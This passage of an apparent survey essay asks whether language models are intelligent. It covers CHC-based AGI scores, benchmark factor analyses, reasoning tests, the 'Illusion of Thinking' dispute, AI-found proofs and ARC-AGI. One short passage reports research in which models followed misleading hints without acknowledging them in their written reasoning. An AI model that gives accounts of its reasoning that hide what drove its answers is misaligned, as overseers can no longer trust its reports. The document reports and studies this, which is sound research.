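| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
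| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Press a key as soon as a signal appears | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 also scored zero on avoiding invented facts, on visual reasoning, and on a card-sorting task in which the test-taker must infer a rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide such gaps with workarounds. For example, a model that can't remember last week's conversation can reread it if the software pastes it into the prompt, but this gets expensive and eventually fails as weeks of material accumulate. The scores date from October 2025 and are poor evidence about newer models, though the definition can still be used to assess those models.

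Defining intelligence as a profile of human abilities has one advantage over definitions that people invent during arguments about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the list of abilities came from earlier research, so nobody can quietly narrow it after seeing what a system does well. It also notes that the definition measures breadth across domains, not success under unfamiliar conditions. A developer could in principle raise most of the ten scores by training on large amounts of similar material, and Chollet would give little credit for that.

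The total score is harder to defend than the list of abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can hide the complete absence of an ability behind excellence in another. How much this matters depends on how the scores are combined. If we count memory storage and retrieval as one ability and weight the resulting nine equally, GPT-5's score rises only from 57% to 61%. But if we use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, both models get zero, because a single zero makes the product zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. That comparison fits the geometric mean better than the simple sum they use, though they concede that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile.

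A profile is also a strange test of whether something is intelligent. A deaf person would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that this person was less intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve 100% for someone who has mastered every dimension they test, which an ordinary graduate has not. The score therefore measures how close a system comes to a very accomplished human on all those dimensions. A system that scores 57% falls short of that person but may still be intelligent, so it would be a mistake to read the score as "57% intelligent".

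The scale also stops at the human level. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis could score no higher. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, avoids this limit by rating performance and breadth separately. Above a beginner's level, the ratings compare a system with skilled adults: it is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. A system can be superhuman at one task and only competent over a wide range. But the paper is much less specific about what to test than Hendrycks and colleagues are. It has no fixed list of tasks, so two evaluators could apply the levels to the same model and disagree about how broad its abilities are.

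### The general factor in language models

CHC theory is based on correlations between people's scores on different tests. Several researchers have asked whether language models show the same correlations, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

Language models' scores on different tests correlate positively, and more strongly than people's do. Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 591 models on 12 tests from a public website in March 2024. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a general factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90% in a much smaller set of 19 models on five benchmarks.

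A general factor describes differences within a group, so these results can't show that any of the models is intelligent. If we tested every laptop sold since 2010 on video editing, spreadsheets and games, the newer and more expensive ones would tend to do better at all three, and a strong general factor would appear. Ilić and Gignac call what they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether the models have intelligence or only achievement, which comes from having learned a great deal.

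The laptop example also suggests where the factor may come from. Bigger models tend to do better on every test. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters (mostly the weights described earlier) correlates at 0.54 with a model's general score, which would account for about 29% of the differences between models. Training data could have the same effect, because a developer who collects more and better text improves the model's answers in both history and arithmetic. Unlike the people in Spearman's studies, models are also products that developers design to beat earlier models on known benchmarks.

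Krakauer tried to remove one of these causes. Release date alone accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each of the five benchmarks. After he subtracted the average improvement over time, the general factor still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation, so progress over time doesn't fully explain it. Differences in size or data could still contribute, because companies often release a large and a small model in the same month. A better test would be to train several models of the same size, give some of them extra mathematics in place of other text, and see whether their reading improves too. An improvement would be evidence of a shared ability, which correlations between released models can't provide.

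The factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer reads this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but accepts that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor.

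He also reports that, with the general factor removed, most benchmarks correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, as these do, subtracting it leaves each model with remainders that add up to nearly zero. A positive remainder on one test must then be offset by negative remainders on others, which by itself produces a mean correlation of about −0.25. The negative average is therefore weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems. The more interesting result is that competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

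A definition based on CHC depends less on the general factor than on the abilities beneath it, and the models' abilities look less human at this level. Ilić and Gignac sorted their 12 tests under four CHC abilities and expected to find four corresponding factors, but the four-factor model didn't produce a usable solution. Besides the general factor, they found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading. For example, they classed both HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and a set of elementary mathematics problems as reasoning tests. The two correlate at just 0.45, while HellaSwag correlates at 0.82 with a reading test on American history. Part of the gap may be noise, since the mathematics test has only 51 questions, and HellaSwag may not belong under reasoning. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that human ability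 categories fit the models.

### Does a test measure the same thing in a machine?

An intelligence test is a way of getting from answers to something we can't observe. A common model of how it works is:

x = ν + λξ + ε

Here x is the score on an item, ξ is the underlying ability, the loading λ is how strongly the score depends on the ability, ν is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε is noise. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if these relationships are the same in both, so that people of equal ability have the same expected score in either group. If only the loadings match, the test has a weaker form called metric invariance, and a difference in average scores may come from the test instead of the ability. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that we need to check for invariance before we interpret a model's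 score on a human test as we would a person's.

When a person repeats a list of nonsense words after hearing it once, the score reflects how much they can hold in memory. A language model that receives the list in its prompt can refer to every word while it answers. Perfect recall then shows that the model can find and copy text, but doesn't measure the limited memory capacity that psychologists wanted to test. Human tests can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-4 scored zero for recognising letters in words, which in an adult would suggest serious trouble with reading. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's difficulty with tokens, which it receives instead of letters.

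The clearest measurements of this problem come from questionnaires about personality and attitudes. These often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am usually quiet". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological instruments to 56 models. Scores for the two kinds of statement had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 among people and 0.61 to 0.81 among models, so a model that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. An item that measures talkativeness in people therefore mostly measures a tendency to agree in models. Such response habits accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation among models, compared with 9 to 16% among people.

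Ability tests are less exposed to this fault, because a model can't solve an equation by agreeing with everything. A failure of invariance also doesn't prove that a model lacks the trait. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that the testing method may have caused the failure. Some human questionnaires fail the same check when researchers compare countries.

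Someone who holds a black-box definition could dismiss the whole problem, because on that definition it matters only whether the model recalls the list, not how. This position is consistent, and Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes seem close to it, since they define AGI by tasks and let evaluators use whatever test of each task is best at the time. But they also say that their battery probes the underlying abilities that people have, and they present CHC as the best-supported theory of human cognition. That support comes from human data. It justifies testing machines against the ten abilities as a sensible checklist of what people can do, but it gives us no reason to expect that a model's skills divide into the same ten parts, or that a high score on one item predicts success on related items as it would in a person.

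### Is there one thing to measure?

Some critics think the search for a measure of intelligence was mistaken from the start. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that any single ability called intelligence exists, according to Antipov's summary of her interview with *Undark*. She told *Scientific American* that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", as quoted in APS's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Her reason is that useful abilities conflict. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission Versus Truth*, the announcement of one of her talks, she argues that exploring, using what one knows to gather resources, and passing on care and culture each require motives and ways of thinking that conflict with the others.

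This can be consistent with a century of positive correlations between abilities. Rich households spend more than poor ones on both housing and travel, so the two correlate positively, even though any household that spends more on its house has less left for travel. Similarly, people could differ in overall resources while each person still faces Gopnik's trade-offs. The general factor would then describe real differences between people, but intelligence would not be a single ability that a designer could increase.

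The philosopher Tim Crane argues that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he compares "intelligent" to "moral" and "rational", words we use to judge how well someone thinks or acts. People can think unintelligently, so intelligence is a quality of some thinking and not the mechanism that produces it. We also apply the word to people who have a sharp sense of what others feel but no gift for mathematics. Crane concludes that no scale could rank people, animals and machines from a bacterium up to a philosopher, and he rejects the idea of superintelligence on the same grounds.

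Crane's point about scales is persuasive, but his last step doesn't follow. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence, after Nick Bostrom, as greatly exceeding human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". We can compare two systems domain by domain without putting them on one scale, just as we can say that one athlete beats another in every event without deciding how many seconds in a sprint are worth a metre in the long jump. If each wins some events, we can't say from this comparison who is better overall. The same is true of a model that beats most people at mathematics but can't remember what happened yesterday. A profile shows where such a model is ahead of people and where it is behind.

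In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose evaluating a model's generality instead of its intelligence. They first define generality as the model's average success over a distribution of tasks. This definition doesn't assume a permanent list of important tasks or a hidden quality behind the scores. It is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and has a similar weakness, because somebody still has to choose the distribution.

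An average can't distinguish a model that fails only the hardest tasks from one that fails at random, so Dhar and colleagues add a second measure. They plot success against difficulty and define generality as 1 divided by the spread of the successes along the difficulty scale. If ψ(h) is the rate of success at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes, the spread is the square root of ∫(h − h̄)²ψ(h)dh. The aim is to reward systems that succeed reliably up to some limit, but the formula as written also rewards a low limit. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond scores about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11. The second system can do everything the first can and much more, but its generality is about 32 times lower. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside another that records how difficult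 a task the system can manage.

Replacing "intelligence" with "generality" therefore doesn't remove the difficult choices, and a composite concept can be useful even if nothing in nature corresponds to it. A price index, for example, helps people set wages even though goods have no general price and the weights are partly a matter of convention. It works because statisticians can base the weights on what households buy. Nobody has an equally good reason for giving hearing the same weight as reasoning, so a total score for intelligence deserves less trust than an inflation figure. Curry similarly concedes in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever* that the everyday word "intelligent" can describe someone accurately, but he thinks it is rarely the best choice because "quick-witted" or "observant" would be more informative.

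A composite also has to predict something. Krakauer cites evidence that human *g* predicts health and success in education and at work. The evidence for models is mixed. The factor studies show that models' scores on one standard benchmark predict their scores on others very well. But Dhar and colleagues found that models that did better on Chollet's ARC puzzles often did not place higher in a ranking based on which answers people prefer.

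## Do language models reason?

Most tests of intelligence include reasoning, and developers call one class of language models "reasoning models". Whether these models reason depends partly on what happens inside them and partly on how demanding a definition of reasoning we use. Some philosophers hold that only a thinker with beliefs can reason, while others set a standard that an animal without language could meet.

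### What counts as reasoning

A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises. For example, all mammals breathe air and all whales are mammals, so all whales breathe air. The same argument in invented words might be that all zimons are glorps and all blargs are zimons, so all blargs are glorps. Someone who accepts the conclusion about whales may have worked it out, or may just know that whales breathe air. Nobody knows anything about blargs, so the only way to reach the conclusion about them is through the form of the argument.

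The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion in order to reason. It isn't enough for a thought about mammals to cause a thought about whales. Millière and Buckner point out that accounts of this kind treat reasoning as something a subject does with beliefs and intentions. On such accounts, if language models have no beliefs, they can't reason, however well they answer questions. Critics object that these accounts exclude unconscious reasoning and most of what animals do.

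Boghossian's condition has testable consequences. A thinker who takes a premise to support a conclusion should reconsider the conclusion when the premise turns out to be false. For example, someone who learns that only some zimons are glorps should stop inferring that all blargs are glorps. A model could pass this test, but passing wouldn't prove that it appreciates the connection between premise and conclusion.

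Nicholas Shea distinguishes between two kinds of steps a system can take. Content-specific steps depend on what the information is about, as when a model completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Other steps follow the same procedure whatever the subject. A system that only associates whales with air will get a syllogism about whales breathing air right but fail when "whales" is replaced with a made-up word like "blargs", while a system that applies a rule about "all" can handle both.

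Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum add two requirements in their account of "bare inferential transitions". The representations must have parts that combine as words do in a sentence, and the rule must be logical, meaning it never leads from truths to a falsehood. A system might picture the blargs as a circle inside the zimons, and the zimons as a circle inside the glorps. It would get the right answer for any choice of words, but its pictures would probably not be enough like sentences to qualify.

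Cameron Buckner wants a minimum standard for reasoning that includes flexible thinking in animals. Under his standard, a system can reason with maps, mental models, judgements of similarity and good rules of thumb. It could conclude that whales breathe air because it represents them as similar to seals and cows. Similarity is little help when an invented word such as "blargs" replaces "whales", so failing on that version wouldn't rule out this kind of reasoning. But the system must use procedures that generalise, not just retrieve memorised answers.

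### Logic and belief

People often fail to separate logic from belief, which psychologists call a content effect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this example: "All students read. Some people who read also write essays ..." Many people accept this argument, but far fewer accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although both versions have the same invalid form. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

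The Wason selection task produces a similar effect. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the participant chooses which to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choices are D and 7, because a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule, but many people choose the 3. Even academic mathematicians score below 50% on this abstract version. People do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that drinkers must be at least 21.

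Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of these kinds and gave them to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5. On syllogisms, both people and models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Models also tended to fail on the syllogisms that people got wrong more often. On the selection task, realistic rules helped people and several of the models, and the models generally scored higher than the people. Both groups did well on a simpler task with openings such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", where content had little effect.

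These results undermine the argument that models can't reason because they show content effects, since people show them too. But the same mistakes can have different causes. A model trained on human writing has learned what people find believable, and it might favour believable conclusions without being able to assess an argument. The better evidence for reasoning is that most of the models, like the people, also responded to the logic of the syllogisms.

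Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms, each in four versions: the original, one with invented words, one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. Six of the models were right more than 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6% and gave the same verdict on all four versions of a syllogism 99% of the time, as a system would if it used a procedure that ignores content.

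Poddar and colleagues' figures for the weaker models are harder to interpret. To measure bias, they subtract a model's accuracy on items where logic and believability conflict from its accuracy on items where the two agree, and they group invented words with unbelievable conclusions. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 agreeing items are invalid arguments, but only 20 of the 78 conflicting items are. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore score 78% on the agreeing items and 26% on the conflicting ones, an apparent belief bias of 52 points even though it ignored believability. They report the largest bias, 47 points, for Llama 3.2 3B, which accepted only 16% of the valid arguments.

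*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing valid arguments only with other valid arguments, and invalid arguments only with other invalid ones. When the model Qwen3-14B answered directly, it recognised 97% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false conclusions. When it wrote out its steps first, the figures were 95% and 93%. The content effect, measured from 0 (believability has no effect) to 1 (believability decides everything), fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

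They also looked for a cause inside the models. For each model, they averaged the internal states that preceded the answer "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid". They did the same for "true" and "false" in a separate task about plain statements. The two differences pointed in similar directions. Adding the "true" difference to a model's internal state could change its verdict on an argument from "invalid" to "valid", so the model was partly confusing validity with truth.

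Writing out steps doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models prompted to work step by step often wrote steps that led to the same biased answer, despite instructions to ignore plausibility.

### Looking for a general procedure

Consistently right answers suggest a general procedure, but researchers can test for one more directly by changing a network's internal states. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer to find the value of a variable in short computer programs. For example, a program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, mixed with irrelevant ones. To find the value of z, the network must trace z to q, q to b, and b to 8.

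The network learned this in three phases. At first it output digits roughly at random and was right about 12% of the time. Then it learned a shortcut, giving the number on the first or second line, and its accuracy rose to 56%. Much later it learned to follow the chain, and its accuracy on programs it had not trained on passed 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues investigated how the network did this by running it on pairs of programs that differed only in the starting number, for example b = 8 and b = 3. They copied internal states from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed to 3. Repeating this at different places in the network let them follow the number from line to line. The network had kept the shortcut, and the general procedure overrode it only where necessary.

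This procedure works for any letters and digits, so it meets Shea's standard. The network learned it from examples, so a transformer can learn such a procedure without a designer building it in. However, the network trained only on these programs, and a language model trained on ordinary text might learn something different.

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the probabilities it assigned to C, the right answer, and B, which repeats the first premise. Early layers favour B. Certain attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, then detect that B has occurred twice, and another head suppresses it. Later heads carry C forward to the answer. When the researchers disabled all other heads, these heads alone matched the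 full model's performance on syllogisms written with letters.

With real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was enough by itself only when the premises were true, and not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Kim and colleagues suspect that the model's knowledge of the world interferes, and another of their experiments supports this more directly. The choice between "blond" and "people" shouldn't depend on whether the argument is about pilots or bakers. Changing the subject made almost no difference on average when the arguments used letters, but it considerably weakened the model's preference for the right answer when they used real words.

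The circuit is some evidence of a procedure that doesn't depend on content, but weak evidence of logic. The model never had to reject an invalid argument in this task, so it could succeed just by avoiding the repeated term. Kim and colleagues contrast this mechanism with the systematic use of logical rules. GPT-2 Medium also completed only 67% of these syllogisms correctly, so we can't infer from its circuit how a model that scores 99% completes them.

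### Do the written steps cause the answer?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it outputs a token. By writing down intermediate results and using them as input, it can solve problems that need a longer chain of operations than a single pass allows. In 2022 researchers found that language models gave better answers when simply asked to "think step by step". Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learn to work through problems this way in training.

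This training often rewards whatever steps led to a correct final answer, so a muddled derivation can be rewarded as much as a valid one. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, doubts that such training encourages written steps that faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

The reasoning steps that language models write are often unreliable as explanations of their answers. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints influenced the models, but the models often didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

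The steps a model writes out can explain its answer badly and still help to produce it, as scribbled numbers may help someone do a sum. The evidence that they help is mixed. Quanta Magazine describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Other researchers found that a string of dots could work as well as readable steps. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal task didn't suffer.

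Kambhampati compares the steps a reasoning model writes out to muttering to oneself to jog one's memory. He hypothesizes that the model performs "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the steps add text that makes a good answer more likely, and their meaning hardly matters.

This may be right about some models and tasks, but the experiments don't establish it in general. In one study, up to 60% of the steps had little effect, but at least 40% had more, and people's rough work also contains plenty of redundant lines. The dots show that extra tokens can help without expressing anything, perhaps because they give the network more room to compute, though that hidden computation could follow a general procedure. For a functionalist, reasoning requires inner states that play the right role, whether or not the model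 describes them accurately. Whether the written argument is convincing or nonsensical is therefore only weak evidence of whether the model reasoned its way to the answer.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, is the best-known experimental case against reasoning models. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two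 involved jumping checkers and stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five discs, but began to fail at about eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

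Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blames the experiment for the collapse. One objection is clearly correct. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat for three, and these have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also gives five pairs as the limit for a boat of that size. A model's failure to solve an unsolvable puzzle is no evidence about its reasoning. But these puzzles don't explain the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and the model typically went wrong after about four.

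Lawsen also argues that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a full solution for 12 discs but not 13. Lawsen recognises that this can't explain failures with eight discs, which need only about 2,550 tokens, and suggests that the models cut those answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may account for some failures, but it doesn't obviously explain why Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs and after move 100 with ten.

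A better explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results may be that small errors accumulate. By Lawsen's formula, a model that gets each token right with probability *p* and never corrects itself gets all *T* tokens right with probability *p*ᵀ. If *p* is 0.999, it would get a five-disc solution (310 tokens) right 73% of the time and an eight-disc solution (2,550 tokens) right 8% of the time. Accuracy could collapse even if the model used the right method throughout. Accumulated errors would also explain why giving the models the algorithm didn't help. But they can't explain the failures in River Crossing, where the models went wrong almost immediately.

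Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because this program is a standard student exercise and the models could have learned it from their training text. Writing the program shows some knowledge of the method, but Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the models could carry it out.

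All of these models are now old. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that a quirk in their training caused the Apple results and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He added that it would be interesting to revisit the results, which suggests he wasn't relying on a full repeat of the experiment. Kambhampati agrees newer models can follow procedures for longer, but he thinks they usually haven't learned the underlying algorithm. To decide between these views, researchers would need to test models on solvable puzzles of many sizes and see whether failures increase as they would if small slips accumulated, or start abruptly beyond the sizes common in training data.

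### Proofs of open problems

A model may have already seen the solution to a solved puzzle, which isn't possible with an open problem. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved one such problem, the unit distance problem, in a single attempt. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and the model disproved his 1946 conjecture about the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz says that the solution combined two parts of mathematics in a way that people hadn't really tried. He adds that mathematicians would regard such a connection as a high point if a person had made it.

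A larger result followed on 6 October, when OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can do it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduced an entirely new construction.

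Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a Lean version completed a day after the original. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, followed in November.

The models could not have recalled a known answer to produce these proofs, because nobody had one. Language models often give arguments that sound right but contain a gap, and the Lean versions rule this out, though people still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture. A model also could not produce a long proof by a lucky guess, as it might on a multiple-choice test.

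Blind search is harder to rule out, and it is one reason Terence Tao spoke of "cleverness" rather than intelligence. But he doesn't think blind search explains every result. By July 2026, someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

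A proof doesn't show how someone found it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises this point about the unit distance result in her conversation with Strogatz. She calls the combination of ideas creative, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many wrong paths the model tried or how it identified the right one. The case reminds her of EURISKO, an early program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas in large numbers. Most of its output was junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting results.

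Some of the 2026 results depended on searching with a known method. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

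The comparison with EURISKO fails because EURISKO relied on a person to tell promising steps from bad ones, and the unit distance model apparently did not. Bubeck says that the model worked through its own written reasoning, without Lean to check it. If so, it had to select the promising steps itself. Even if it began by trying combinations almost at random, it needed some sensitivity to whether one statement follows from another. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence on this point, because Alpöge guided the work for months and did some of the selecting.

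This makes a strong case that the best models reason by Buckner's standard, since memorised answers can't explain a new proof. They probably meet Shea's standard too, at least in mathematics. To produce a new construction, a system must apply familiar kinds of inference to objects that no training text discusses, as with the blargs. But that evidence is indirect, because researchers have traced such procedures in detail only in much smaller networks. Whether the models make bare inferential transitions depends on the format of their internal representations, which a proof doesn't reveal. By Boghossian's standard, even a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would not count as reasoning unless it regarded each step as supporting the next.

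## Can language models abstract, and generalise to problems unlike their training?

Generalisation is success on cases that differ from those a system learned from, so its significance depends on how different the cases are. People often describe the difference with two terms from curve fitting, interpolation and extrapolation. Suppose a system learns from five points on the curve y = x², at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and joins them with straight lines. Predicting the value at x = 2.5 is interpolation, because the new case lies between known ones. The system predicts 6.5, close to the true value of 6.25. Predicting the value at x = 8 is extrapolation, because the new case lies beyond the known ones. The system has to extend its last line, which gives 44 when the true value is 64. A system that had found the rule "multiply the number by itself" would get both right.

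Critics often say that language models only interpolate between their training examples, but "between" is hard to define for text. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a standard geometric definition. A new case is an interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. They argue that interpolation almost never happens in more than 100 dimensions.

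A calculation shows why. If 1,000 training points have random, independent coordinates, a new point has a 2 in 1,001 chance of being higher or lower than all of them on any one coordinate, which would put it outside the hull. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 3,000 coordinates. The chance that a new point stays within range on all of them is (999/1001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 400.

By this definition, a network extrapolates whether it recognises a new photograph of a cat or mistakes the cat for a dog. The definition is therefore a poor guide to how well a system generalises, as Balestriero and colleagues themselves point out. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) argues in response that real images are far from random and often lie on a surface with many fewer dimensions, where a network might still interpolate. The definition is also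 hard to apply to text, which has no natural coordinates. A model turns tokens into lists of numbers, so which sentences lie between which others depends on the model.

Comparing the procedures that solve two problems is more useful than comparing the problems themselves. A particular sum of two nine-digit numbers has probably never appeared in print, but anyone who can add can do it. A problem is unlike the training data in a more demanding sense if the procedures that worked on the training cases don't solve it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, used a version of this idea to check that its puzzle games differed from one another. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its report on the games, two games were probably too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each solution took 100 lines, the games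 would fail the check if a single 100-line program could play both.

Nobody can run this check against trillions of words of training text. Researchers instead write new problems and keep them private.

### An ARC puzzle by hand

Each puzzle in Chollet's ARC benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, then apply it to a new input. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle that is easy to do by hand. Every grid is three cells by three. Each input row contains one grey cell, and each output row is a single colour.

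| Row | Example 1 | Example 2 | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | grey on the right → green | grey on the right → green | grey on the right → ? |
| Middle | grey in the middle → yellow | grey on the right → green | grey on the left → ? |
| Bottom | grey on the left → red | grey on the right → green | grey in the middle → ? |

The position of the grey cell decides the colour each row turns. In both examples, every row that turns green has its grey cell on the right. Example 1 alone would also fit a rule that the top row turns green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red, but example 2 rules this out because all its rows turn green. The rows of the new grid should therefore be green, red and yellow.

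The examples in an ARC puzzle never fully determine its rule. Researchers have written programs that generate more cases of each puzzle, and one of them extends this puzzle to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Its rule fits all the examples, but Beger and colleagues note that a solver would have little reason to infer it. To succeed at ARC, a system has to choose, from the rules that fit, the one that people would find natural.

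### How the three versions of ARC-AGI fell

The foundation has released three versions of the benchmark. The best scores here come from the ARC Prize leaderboard.

| Version | What its designers wanted to exclude | Human result | Early AI score | Best AI score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Memorised answers and patterns learned from many similar cases | 64% on average, on a public set | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
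| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Success with only short, simple inferences | People could solve every puzzle | 24% (best contest entry of 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Success that depends on instructions, a stated goal or ready-made examples | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 0.5% | 100% |

The first version stayed difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of the 2020 contest searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a system trains further on a puzzle's own examples before answering. A preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 76% on a private set at its low-effort setting and 88% at high effort. The human average of 64% comes from a somewhat easier set, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike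 Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025).

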